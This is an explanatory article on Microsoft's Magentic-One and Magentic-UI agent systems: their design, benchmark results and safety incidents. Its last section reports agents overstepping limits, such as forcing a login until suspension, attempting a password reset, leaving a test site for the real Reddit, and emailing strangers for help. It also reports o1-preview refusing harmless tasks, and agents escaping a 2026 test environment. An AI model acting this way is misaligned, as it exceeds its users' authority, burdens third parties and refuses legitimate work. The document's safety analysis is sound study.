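# Magentic-One and Magentic-UI: Microsoft's multi-agent systems and the risks seen in them

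## How Magentic-One carries out a task

Magentic-One is an open-source system that carries out multi-step computer tasks on a person's behalf. It searches the web, reads files, and writes and runs code. Microsoft Research released it in November 2024. The accompanying technical report, *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), describes the design, the tests and some risky actions the system attempted. In 2025 Microsoft released a successor, Magentic-UI, which keeps a person in control while it works.

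Magentic-One is made up of agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. An agent can, for example, open a restaurant's website and book a table, whereas a chatbot can only suggest the restaurant. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems. In a single-agent system, one model in one loop does all the perceiving, planning and acting, however many tools it has. A multi-agent system has several model-driven agents that pass messages to one another. Magentic-One has five agents, although one of them contains no language model.

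Because agents take actions, their mistakes can do damage outside the conversation. Magentic-One runs on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for multi-agent programs. On the reference page for the code, *autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one*, Microsoft tells users to run every task in a container, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach on the host computer. It also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent that reads it. This danger is hard to avoid for a system that browses the open web, because much of what it reads comes from strangers.

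### The Orchestrator's two loops

The lead agent, the Orchestrator, plans the task, tells another agent what to do, reads the reply and judges whether the team is making progress. It does not operate the browser or open files itself. Fourney and colleagues built it as two nested loops, each with its own written record.

The outer loop starts when a task arrives, and the Orchestrator records it in the task ledger. Before planning, the Orchestrator sorts information under four headings: facts that the request supplies or that it has verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. A language model retains a lot of information from its training, but some of it is wrong. Recording this information as guesses lets the other agents use it when they are stuck or short of time, with less risk that they mistake it for established fact.

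The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its team members and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to an agent. The plan is included in the prompt as a hint, and neither the Orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow it.

The inner loop does the work. In every round the Orchestrator fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions:

- Has the team fully satisfied the request?
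- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction or question should that agent receive?

A "yes" to the first question ends the task. The Orchestrator uses the second and third to detect repetition or a lack of progress, and adds one to a stall counter whenever it finds either. In the experiments, it replanned only when the count exceeded a threshold of 2, that is, on the third stall. Until the count exceeds the threshold, it picks the next agent and continues.

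Once the count passes the threshold, the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop and reflects on what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what it might do differently. It updates the facts and guesses in the task ledger and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts (the messages and results each model has in view), and the inner loop starts again. An agent therefore has no record of the earlier attempt beyond what the Orchestrator passes on.

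The cycle also stops at a preset limit on time or attempts. Either way, the Orchestrator rereads the transcript and the ledger and reports an answer or, failing that, its best guess. The ledgers seem to help, since performance fell by 31% when the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler lead agent that kept none. But the Orchestrator alone judges whether its team has satisfied the request, and the design has no separate checker to overrule it if it is wrong.

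### The four agents it directs

WebSurfer operates a Chromium-based web browser. It turns each request from the Orchestrator into a single action, such as visiting an address, scrolling, clicking or typing, then returns a screenshot and a written description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, with the Orchestrator as the expert who cannot touch the customer's screen.

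To click a button, the model has to specify where it is on the page. The system therefore puts numbered marks on the elements in the screenshot, and the model picks one, a technique called set-of-marks prompting. The model also gets a text description of what lies outside the visible part of the page, so that it can decide whether to scroll. For long documents, WebSurfer can summarise the full text or answer a question about it in one action, so the Orchestrator does not have to tell it to scroll down repeatedly. WebSurfer cannot hover over or drag items, which limits its use of maps. It also cannot watch videos, though it can often use a transcript or captions instead.

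FileSurfer does a similar job for local files. It lists folders and opens PDFs, Office documents, images, audio and video in a viewer that converts everything to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for features such as headings. The viewer is read-only, so FileSurfer cannot alter what it opens. Because of the conversion, FileSurfer cannot answer questions about a document's figures or layout. It also cannot interpret music, because it processes audio by transcribing speech.

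Coder writes programs and analyses what the other agents have collected. The researchers describe it as a simple agent. It writes a new standalone Python program for each request and must rewrite the entire program to fix a bug, so it is poorly suited to working on existing software spread over many files. It also sometimes fails because it relies on functions from its earlier programs that are no longer available.

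ComputerTerminal runs the code that Coder writes. It can also run shell commands, for instance to install a missing programming library. It is the agent without a language model, so it executes the code and commands it receives deterministically and does not check whether they are harmful. Any protection has to come from elsewhere. According to Microsoft's reference page, if the developer does not specify where code should run, the system uses Docker, a common container program, when it is available and otherwise runs the code directly on the local machine. Nobody has to approve the code first unless the developer adds an approval step.

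### A worked example

In the web announcement of the system, also titled *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues follow one task from start to finish. It comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for several steps and tools. The user supplies an image of a Python script and a list of strings. The script, run on those strings, prints a web address. At that address is a program in C++, another programming language, which the system must compile and run in order to return the sum of the third and fifth integers. After the Orchestrator has made its plan, the work goes as follows:

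1. FileSurfer opens the image and extracts the Python code.
2. Coder analyses the code and provides a version to run.
3. ComputerTerminal runs it and gets the web address.
4. WebSurfer goes to the address and extracts the C++ code.
5. Coder analyses the C++ code.
6. ComputerTerminal runs it.
7. The Orchestrator judges the task complete and gives the answer.

Nothing goes wrong in that run. An invented example of a failure helps show what the ledgers are for. Suppose FileSurfer misreads one character in the image, so the script prints the address of a page that doesn't exist. Step 4 then fails repeatedly.

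| Progress ledger (illustration) | After the first failure | After the second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Request satisfied? | No | No |
| Repeating itself? | No | Yes |
| Making progress? | No | No |
| Next agent | WebSurfer | WebSurfer |
| Instruction | Load the address again | Search the web for the address |
| Stall counter | 1 | 2 |

The task ledger has not changed. It still lists the C++ code as a fact to look up, and the plan is still for WebSurfer to fetch it. If the web search also finds nothing, the counter reaches 3 and the Orchestrator replans. It might add a verified fact (the printed address leads to no page) and a guess (the code taken from the image contains an error) to the task ledger. The new plan would then start with FileSurfer reading the image again.

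The useful idea comes only after three wasted rounds. A lower stall threshold would have produced it sooner, but it would also have discarded every agent's context even if a page had only been slow to load. No threshold is obviously right. Microsoft's source code for a later version of AutoGen allows three stalls by default and limits a run to 20 turns.

### The case for several agents

Fourney and colleagues give several reasons for dividing the tools among agents instead of giving them all to one. The most concrete is that it reduces the number of choices a model faces at once. A single agent with every tool would have to pick among dozens of actions at each step. In Magentic-One, the Orchestrator only has to decide that the next step requires browsing, and WebSurfer then chooses an action such as clicking or scrolling.

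Software engineering is another reason to use separate agents. A developer can improve the browser agent without changing the one that writes code, and can give each agent the model that suits it. In one configuration, the researchers used OpenAI's o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, for Coder and the Orchestrator's outer loop, and kept GPT-4o for the rest. WebSurfer could not use o1-preview because the model accepted only text and could not read screenshots. The researchers expect that smaller, cheaper models could eventually do some of the simpler work.

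Microsoft's researchers also defend dividing the work by tool, since a good browser agent is useful to any team. Many other multi-agent systems copy a human office, with a "researcher", a "data analyst" and a "critic". The researcher and the analyst may both need to use a browser and write code, so the developer ends up building the same abilities twice. The argument is sensible, but it rests on the Microsoft team's experience, and they call for future work to compare the two kinds of team.

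Modularity now looks like a weaker argument for the design. Developers can add or remove agents without rewriting the others, but the report's list of limitations notes that an agent the task does not need can distract the Orchestrator and may lower performance. Tyler Payne, a research engineer at Microsoft, describes a more general form of the problem in the talk *Tool-space Interference*, based on work from the summer of 2025. Payne says that adding a reasonable agent or tool can make the whole system worse. In Payne's example, Magentic-One is given a task about git, the version-control program, and the Orchestrator must first decide whether to use the terminal or the browser. Developers who control the whole system can correct a wrong choice by adjusting the prompts, but when users add tools from elsewhere, no one has adjusted the system for that combination.

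The larger gap is that Fourney and colleagues did not compare Magentic-One's performance with that of a single agent using the same tools. They believe the multi-agent design is a principal reason for their results, and point out that most other leading systems also used multiple agents, but they leave measuring the advantage to future research. Their test without ledgers does not measure it either, because it still used a team of several agents.

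Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, came closer to the missing experiment. They ran one single-agent system and six multi-agent systems on the 165 public validation questions of GAIA, all with the same model (GPT-4.1) and the same tools. The single agent answered 62 questions correctly (37.6%). Five of the multi-agent systems answered between 59 and 65 correctly, which is not a meaningful difference. The sixth, Jarvis, answered 77 correctly and used about 28% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the single agent.

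Jarvis is also the system most like Magentic-One, since its controller plans the task and hands parts of it to executors. That is only mildly encouraging for the design, because each system had one run, Magentic-One was not among them, and the "single" agent could pass web research to a search helper. On ten other benchmarks, nine of which allowed no tool beyond running Python, Jarvis scored 69.3% against the single agent's 76.7%. If planning and delegating help, they may help mainly on tasks that need a variety of tools.

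Research outside GAIA is less favorable to multi-agent systems. A team of agents makes many more model calls than one agent, and a single model also improves when it answers several times and takes a majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies with this in mind. The multi-agent systems scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single-model baselines that had repeated samples or a matched budget. Much of this evidence comes from debates, in which agents discuss the same question, which is quite different from a browser agent and a terminal splitting up a job.

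*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that one agent does as well as several or better on questions that require chaining facts together, given equal reasoning budgets. However, the paper argues on theoretical grounds that several agents should become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of the material in its context. This could plausibly happen in a long task full of web pages and screenshots, so I expect any real advantage of Magentic-One's multi-agent design to appear in such tasks.

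### From AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft has since moved on from AutoGen, the framework Magentic-One was built on, but has kept Magentic-One's design. On 1 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent Framework, which combines ideas from AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for business software. AutoGen went into maintenance mode, and Microsoft told VentureBeat that it would still receive bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features. A copy of AutoGen's introductory page on GitHub now describes the project as "community managed going forward", which seems to promise less support than Microsoft described to VentureBeat.

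Agent Framework keeps the two loops in its "magentic" pattern. A manager agent takes the Orchestrator's place, using default prompts from the original report, and the developer supplies the other agents. The progress ledger still records answers to the same five questions. The developer sets limits on rounds, stalls and restarts, and can have a person approve the plan before work begins. This approval step is on by default in the version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and off by default in the Python version. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced that the pattern was stable in both versions.

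"Stable" here describes the software, not how well the teams perform. Microsoft cautions in its documentation that the pattern's performance outside the original Magentic-One design is "untested". The sample team on the same page has a coder and a "researcher" that is told not to do calculations. Fourney and colleagues had argued against dividing agents by role in this way.

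## How well the systems completed tasks, alone and with help

In 2024, Magentic-One completed 38% of the tasks on one public benchmark, where people scored 92%, and 33% on another, where people scored 78%. Newer agents score far higher, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. The experiments behind them are still useful because they give some idea of which parts of the design mattered and how much a person's help might add.

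### What the benchmarks ask

Fourney and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena. GAIA has 465 questions at three levels of difficulty, each with one short correct answer. To answer one question, an agent has to find the US cities where presidents were born, look up their coordinates and work out which two are farthest apart from west to east. A program checks the agent's answer against the correct one, allowing for small differences in format. The answers to 165 validation questions are public, but the answers to the other 300, which make up the test set, are secret.

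AssistantBench has 214 questions that would take a person several minutes of browsing, such as which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15. Its main measure, accuracy, gives partial credit. WebArena has 812 tasks on working imitations of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Its scripts can check the state of the site as well as the agent's answer, for instance whether the agent posted a comment. WebArena has no secret test set.

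Agents change the computers they work on, so one test can affect the next. If a task needs a programming library that the machine lacks, the first system tested has to discover the problem and install the library. The next system finds it already installed and looks better than it is. An agent that deletes the wrong file could spoil every later task. The Microsoft team therefore wrote AutoGenBench, a testing tool that starts each task in a fresh Docker container. Researchers can also run many containers at once to see how much scores vary between repeats.

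### Magentic-One's scores in 2024

The researchers ran the experiments between August and October 2024 and compared the results with the public leaderboards as of 21 October. They used the same team of agents for all three benchmarks, changing only the answer-format instructions and some set-up for the WebArena sites.

| Score (%) | GAIA, test set | AssistantBench accuracy, test set | WebArena, all tasks |
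|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the agent team | 6.7 | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o | 32.3 | 25.3 | 32.8 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38.0 | 27.7 | not reported |
| Best other system | 40.5 | 26.4 | 57.1 |
| People | 92.0 | not reported | 78.2 |

Much of the AssistantBench figure comes from partial credit, since only 13.3% of the answers matched exactly. The WebArena column has a gap because OpenAI's o1-preview refused 26% of the tasks on the code-hosting site and 12% of those on the shop's administration pages. Fourney and colleagues judged that this made a fair comparison impossible. One harmless task it refused was to create a group called "webagent" and add some members.

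WebArena has no secret test set, so developers can tune a system on the same tasks they report results for. To guard against this, the Microsoft team split the tasks, debugging on 422 validation tasks and running the other 390 only once as a test. Magentic-One completed 35.1% of the validation tasks and 30.5% of the test tasks. The researchers interpreted this gap as at least mild over-fitting, meaning that the system had become too closely adapted to the tasks used for debugging. That is plausible, but the gap could also be due to chance, since a standard test of the difference gives a z of about 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

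Fourney and colleagues also suggest that the overhead of using a team of agents is worthwhile on long tasks but a hindrance on short ones. The AssistantBench results fit this, since Magentic-One beat the best comparable system on the hardest questions and lost to it on the easiest. On GAIA, the version with o1-preview showed the opposite pattern. It scored slightly above the leading system on level 1, the easiest (54.8% against 53.8%), and below it on level 3, the hardest (22.9% against 26.5%).

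### What "statistically comparable" means

The headline claim for Magentic-One was that it performed comparably to the best systems on GAIA and AssistantBench. Fourney and colleagues call two scores statistically comparable when a z-test finds no significant difference between them at the 5% level. For two systems with scores p₁ and p₂ on n tasks each, and an average score p, the calculation is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

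On GAIA's 300 test questions, the leader, omne v0.1, scored 40.53% and Magentic-One scored 38.0%. The gap is 2.5 percentage points, and the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would often produce, is 4.0 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a z of about 0.6, so the difference is well within what chance would produce.

Finding no significant difference is weaker than showing that the systems are equally good. With 300 questions, a gap must be nearly 8 points to be statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a true lead for omne of up to about 10 points. Magentic-One with GPT-4o alone scored 32.3%, significantly below omne (z of about 2.1), so on GAIA the claim of no significant difference holds only for the version with o1-preview.

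On WebArena, Magentic-One completed 267 of the 812 tasks, or 32.9%. Fourney and colleagues say that WebPilot, another GPT-4o system, did significantly better, with 37.2%. But the gap is 4.3 points and the standard error is 2.4, so z is about 1.8. That is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction.

Two other calculations would give their result. A one-sided test checks only whether WebPilot is better and requires a z-score of 1.645. The researchers might instead have checked whether WebPilot's score fell outside Magentic-One's margin of error, whose upper end is about 36%, but that ignores the margin of error in WebPilot's score. Their appendix specifies a z-test but not which kind. WebPilot was probably better, but the evidence is borderline by the usual standard.

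A paired test such as McNemar's would have been more sensitive. It uses only the tasks that one system solved and the other failed, so questions that are easy or hard for everyone don't affect it. Fourney and colleagues could not use it because they had only the other systems' average scores. Even a paired test needs many tasks. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) applied McNemar's test to two agents that scored 76.4% and 72.7% on GAIA's 165 validation questions, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

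### Which parts mattered, and where runs failed

The Microsoft team removed parts of the GPT-4o version one at a time and reran GAIA's validation questions to see what each part contributed. Besides the 31% fall without the ledgers, removing any one of the other four agents lowered the score by between 21% (for Coder or ComputerTerminal) and 39% (for FileSurfer). These percentages are relative to the score of the full system, which answered only about a third of the questions. A 21% fall is therefore about 11 questions out of 165, which could be chance, but the fall without FileSurfer is too large to dismiss as chance.

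The remaining agents sometimes made up for missing ones. When the team could not run code, FileSurfer read a program and worked out what it would print. When FileSurfer was removed, the others looked online for a PDF viewer. The removal tests therefore understate how much the team normally uses each agent.

The researchers used GPT-4o to analyze the logs because reading them by hand would have taken too long. GPT-4o wrote a post-mortem for each task, labeled the causes of failure and merged similar labels over several rounds. The most common label was for agents that kept repeating an action that wasn't working, such as running the same failed search without changing the words. The second was for tasks that the agents marked as complete without checking the result. The third was for poor navigation, such as clicking through one tab after another to find a settings page. Poor navigation was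 especially frequent on WebArena.

The ranking depends on how accurately GPT-4o read the logs, but the first two problems are easy to connect to the design. The stall counter is supposed to catch repetition, but in many runs it evidently did so too late or not at all. The Orchestrator alone decides whether a task is finished, so unchecked answers are to be expected.

Failures like these also cost money and take time. Magentic-One needed dozens of model calls for most tasks, and Fourney and colleagues estimate that each task took perhaps several dollars and tens of minutes. None of the three benchmarks measures this. The system also remembered nothing between tasks, so on WebArena it had to rediscover how to find a user's profile whenever a task required it, which the researchers describe as "exhausting and frustrating to watch".

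### Magentic-UI working alone

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared the system with fully autonomous ones by removing the user from the team and approving every action automatically. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, Magentic-UI scored 42.5% on GAIA's test set and 27.6% on AssistantBench. Both scores are statistically indistinguishable from Magentic-One's, so the changes made for the user's benefit don't seem to have harmed performance. Magentic-UI was still far behind the leading system on GAIA, which had reached 80% by July 2025.

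Magentic-UI looked stronger on two web browsing benchmarks. On WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, it scored 82.2%, against 89.1% for the best system listed. On WebGames, a set of 53 small browser puzzles, it scored 45.5%. The next-best system scored 43.1%, a difference of about one puzzle, and people scored 95.7%.

These two scores are weak evidence of how well the full team performs. For WebVoyager, the researchers ran WebSurfer without the other specialists. For WebGames, they used WebSurfer and FileSurfer and gave WebSurfer two extra tools, one for uploading files and one for right-clicking and holding a click. They list the WebGames score under o4-mini but give the model as GPT-4o in their note to the table.

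Each WebGames puzzle reveals a password once solved, so an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. Magentic-UI made a new plan in 52.9% of those tasks, about as often as it failed. GAIA gives no signal that an answer is right, so the system has to decide when to stop.

### Adding a simulated user

Mozannar and colleagues then tested whether help from a user would raise the score. They used 162 of GAIA's validation questions, ran the agents on GPT-4o and had a second language model play the user. The simulated user, which had no tools, commented on the plan before work began and answered when the agents asked for help. If Magentic-UI produced no final answer, the simulated user gave one.

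| Who helped | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | none |
| o4-mini, a stronger model than the agents' own | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, with side information about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The side information included a human-written, step-by-step solution to each GAIA question. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light feedback can improve accuracy, at a fraction of the cost of having people do the tasks. They call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real user can step in at any time.

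The 51.9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The number of tasks completed correctly rose from about 49 to 84, a gain of 35. But the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, and the written solutions often contain the correct answer. The researchers had tuned the user's instructions to stop it from giving answers away, but found that it still did so in up to 6% of the tasks in which Magentic-UI gave the final answer, or roughly 8 more.

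So the user may have supplied the answer in about 37 tasks, slightly more than the whole gain. This worst case assumes that the user was always right and that the agents would have failed all of those tasks alone, and neither is likely. A breakdown of the score by who gave the answer would show how much the guidance helped, but Mozannar and colleagues do not provide one. The lower-bound argument has a similar weakness, because few real users start with a written solution to the task they are delegating.

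The test with o4-mini avoids the problem of written solutions, so its gain of 12 points is better evidence that advice can help. But the gain may reflect what a better model adds, with or without a user in the loop. Magentic-UI running on o4-mini with no user scored 42.5% on GAIA's test set, almost exactly what the GPT-4o agents scored with o4-mini advising them. The two sets of questions differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. The advisory arrangement could cost less than running o4-mini throughout if the stronger model does only a small part of the work.

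### Scores in late 2026

Agents have now passed the human score on GAIA. The top entry on GAIA's own leaderboard, from CustomGPT.ai in June 2026, combines several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It scored 93.4% on the test set and 87.8% on level 3, where Magentic-One scored 22.9%.

GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the validation questions because it was "no longer informative". The answers are public, so an agent that searches the web can come across them. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes how the developers of an agent called Leni checked for this by scanning their logs for the addresses of pages known to carry GAIA material. Leni scored 75.2% on the validation questions, but its developers regard the secret test set as the decisive comparison.

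Progress on web tasks has been just as fast. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists a best score of 74.3% on WebArena, close to the human score of 78.2%, and 99.2% on WebVoyager. The leading developers have largely moved on to harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement has no result for GAIA or WebArena. It reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of long desktop jobs across several programs, and 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to locate hard-to-find facts online. Claude Fable 5.1 leads OSWorld 2.0 with 77.9%.

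### The Fara models

Microsoft's later web agent Fara-7B, released in November 2025, is a single model instead of a multi-agent system. It uses screenshots to choose where to click or type. With 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), it is small enough to run on a personal computer, and it costs a few cents per task.

Magentic-One helped to train Fara-7B, a model that uses websites. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) explains that training such a model requires many recorded examples of people using websites, and that paying people to produce them is slow and expensive. The researchers instead used a team of agents built on Magentic-One. An Orchestrator directed a WebSurfer through invented tasks and kept a ledger at every step, noting among other things whether the last action had worked and whether WebSurfer was repeating itself. Other models then checked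 the results and threw out the failures.

Many attempts failed. Only 3% of the flight-booking tasks passed in the basic set-up, compared with 43% of the simpler tasks from the largest source of websites. Repetition, the most common fault in the 2024 logs, was still a problem. The researchers discarded up to a quarter of the completed runs on long shopping lists because WebSurfer had got stuck in a loop. Even so, each successful example cost only about a dollar, and the researchers trained Fara-7B on 145,000 of them.

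The Fara1.5 models followed in 2026, in three sizes. The table gives their scores on WebVoyager and on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% |
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 88.6% | 72.3% |

A language model did the grading for all of these scores, which may therefore be too high. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* announcement also reports an evaluation by Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents. In that evaluation, people checked each task, and Fara-7B scored 62% on WebVoyager, compared with 73.5% when a model did the grading. A language model also judged Magentic-UI's 82.2% on the same benchmark.

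For Fara1.5, Microsoft replaced the Magentic-One team that had produced the examples with one model, GPT-5.4, which calls its tools in a loop and can ask a simulated user questions (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, *Fara1.5*). The new arrangement scored 83% on Online-Mind2Web, against 67% for the old one. Microsoft's researchers therefore no longer needed an Orchestrator to get their best results in browsing, but this does not prove that one agent is better than several, because the newer model may account for much or all of the gain.

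## What Magentic-One's agents did that was risky, and what the report advised

While Microsoft's researchers were building and testing Magentic-One, its agents got an account suspended, tried to leave a test website for the real one, accepted websites' legal terms and tried to recruit strangers to help them. The agents did these things while trying to finish ordinary tasks. Nobody had told them to, and no attacker was involved.

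### What happened in each incident

In the first incident that Fourney and colleagues describe, a misconfiguration kept the agents from logging in to one of WebArena's imitation websites. The agents kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password. The researchers don't say exactly what stopped the reset. Sites usually email the reset link to the account holder, so the agents may have had no way to open it.

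Another incident involved WebArena's working forum, which is filled with posts copied from Reddit. WebArena's tasks call the forum "Reddit", but it runs on different software called Postmill. In some runs the agents noticed the difference and tried to do the task on the real Reddit, but the team's network restrictions blocked them. Without the block, a task such as posting a comment could have reached real people if the agents had also had an account. The researchers added a note to the prompt explaining that the site was a Postmill forum with data from Reddit, and wrote similar notes for three other WebArena sites.

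The agents also accepted cookie notices and websites' terms and conditions without involving a person, and nothing stopped them. The researchers report only one step that the agents refused on their own, which was solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. In the other incidents, whatever stopped the agents came from outside the model.

Fourney and colleagues were more worried by the agents' attempts to recruit people to help them. In a handful of cases, the agents tried to post on social media or email textbook authors. Once they drafted a freedom of information request, which is a formal demand for a public body's records. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the tools or accounts they needed, or because a human observer stopped them. The attempts continued until the researchers prompted the agents not to make them.

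The lack of an account is weak protection because it was part of the test setup. Someone who wants an agent to handle their email will log it in, and the same plan could then lead it to send a message.

### How persistence can lead to such steps

None of the five questions in the progress ledger is about whether a step is allowed. When a login keeps failing, the Orchestrator eventually has to consider a different approach, and resetting the password is a sensible one. Replanning also clears every agent's context, so WebSurfer may have returned to the login page with no record of its failed attempts. Fourney and colleagues don't trace the incident step by step, so this explanation is likely but not established.

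The agents' environment also contributed, because a login that should have worked failed and the forum was a copy of Reddit. A person told to work on Reddit might well leave a copy for the real site. A diligent researcher might also email a textbook's author when the answer isn't online. Such an email is risky when an agent sends it because it takes up a stranger's time, may seem to come from the user, and can't be unsent.

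In the login case, the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. Magentic-One has no built-in step for telling the user that the password doesn't work and asking what to do. Its design pushes the agents to keep trying something else until the run reaches its preset limit.

Fourney and colleagues give no rates for this behavior, so it is hard to tell how common it was. The three benchmarks contain 1,491 tasks, and the team ran some of them repeatedly, so a handful of recruitment attempts would be well under 1% of runs if they all came from the benchmarks. But that estimate includes only the attempts somebody noticed. The automated log analysis looked for the causes of failure, so it could easily have missed an agent that accepted a site's terms and then answered correctly. The login incident also happened during development, when the set-up still had faults. The incidents show that agents can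 take such steps, but they don't help much in estimating how often a finished system would.

### Precautions and advice

The team ran every task in a container and used synthetic websites where it could. It chose models with strong alignment, which are trained to follow people's intentions and refuse harmful requests, and used filters to check the text going into and out of them. It also monitored the logs during and after each run.

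Before release, Fourney and colleagues ran red-team exercises, with testers acting as attackers. The exercises covered harmful content, prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). In their web announcement, they report "no increased risk from our design" but give no figures. The claim is a comparison, presumably with the underlying models, so it doesn't establish how vulnerable those models already were.

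The report advises others who run such agents to apply strict least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, and "maximum oversight". It also proposes that agents learn to distinguish actions that are easy to reverse, those that take some effort to reverse and those that cannot be undone. Its examples of actions that are hard to reverse are deleting files, sending emails and filing forms. It says the system should pause and ask a person before taking a costly or irreversible action, which Magentic-UI's action guard later put into practice.

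Setting the incidents against this advice shows where it is strong and where it has gaps.

| What the agents did | What stopped them | Precaution most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a failed login | The site suspended the account | None clearly, though someone watching the logs live might step in |
| Tried to reset the password | Not specified | Pausing for approval, or withholding access to the recovery email |
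| Headed for the real Reddit | Network restrictions | Least privilege, applied to websites |
| Accepted cookies and terms | Nothing | None clearly |
| Tried to email people or post for help | Missing tools or accounts, or a human observer | Pausing before sending, or withholding the accounts |
| Drafted a freedom of information request | Missing tools or accounts, or a human observer | Pausing before filing |

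Containers are missing from the last column because they protect the host computer, which none of these incidents threatened. An agent in a container with internet access can still send an email or agree to a contract. The Reddit case needed a separate restriction on which sites the browser could reach.

The report's advice doesn't fit the failed logins well, because each attempt was harmless on its own and within the agents' permissions. The attempts were a problem only because there were so many. A cap on login attempts would have solved this, but the report doesn't propose one.

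Accepting terms is harder to guard against. Least privilege doesn't help, since any agent that can click a link can click "accept". Pausing for approval would work only if the system treated acceptance as a high-stakes action, and whether it is one depends on the terms. Asking the user about every cookie notice would interrupt them on many sites, and they might soon approve the requests without reading them.

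### Risks the report foresaw

Fourney and colleagues also describe dangers they expected but had not yet seen. Agents on the public web could fall for the same phishing, social engineering and misinformation that fool people. If an agent holds a user's personal information, for example to fill in a form, a fake website could collect it. Attackers who expect agents to visit a site could plant prompt injections there.

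The researchers say agents are easy to fool, and point out as evidence that WebSurfer only occasionally noticed that the Postmill forum wasn't Reddit. This is suggestive, but it differs from phishing because the task itself had called the site Reddit, so WebSurfer was trusting its instructions as well as the page.

The report suggests giving agents tools to check web addresses for typosquatting, in which someone registers a slight misspelling of a well-known address. The tools would also check a site's certificate, which lets a browser confirm that it has reached the address it requested. Developers could also add phishing examples to a model's training so that it learns to reject them.

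These measures address real threats, but they would not have prevented the Reddit incident, because the real Reddit would have passed every check. Training against phishing might even have made such incidents more common, because the agents had correctly recognized an imitation and looked for the genuine site, which is roughly what that training teaches.

The last foreseen risk is gradual escalation. In a crescendo attack, someone starts with a harmless request and asks for slightly more each time. Once the model has a record of complying, the attacker asks for something the model would have refused at the start. Fourney and colleagues suggest that a malicious agent, or an unlucky accident, could produce the same pattern inside a multi-agent system. In an invented example, the Orchestrator might ask WebSurfer to find a textbook's author, then to find the author's address, then to find a webmail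 page, and finally to send a message.

The researchers regard filters on prompts and responses as a reasonable short-term defense. That makes sense for crescendo attacks, because the last request is often harmful on its own and a filter can catch it without the earlier conversation. It is less convincing for accidents like those the team observed, since a polite email to an author contains nothing a filter would flag. For the longer term, the researchers ask developers to align models for multi-turn conversations and to keep running red-team exercises.

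### Agent incidents disclosed in 2026

Two years later, more capable agents broke into real computer systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. Anthropic and outside testers disclosed others. Many of these agents were running with reduced safeguards in cybersecurity tests and had been told to attack something, so the incidents don't show how released products behave. Still, some of the causes were also seen in Magentic-One.

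Persistence is the clearest example. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns that contributed to it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

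The agents there also looked for help. In an earlier training run, one had left a note asking other agents for a missing file. During the incident, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, much as Magentic-One's agents had tried to email textbook authors. This time, another agent rejected the idea. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

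Misleading test environments have also appeared elsewhere. In a separate post about outside testing, OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise run by the security company Irregular, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A misconfiguration had left the internet connected, and the model mistook the real site for part of the simulation and broke into it. Magentic-One's agents, by contrast, recognized that they were on a copy of a site and went to the original.

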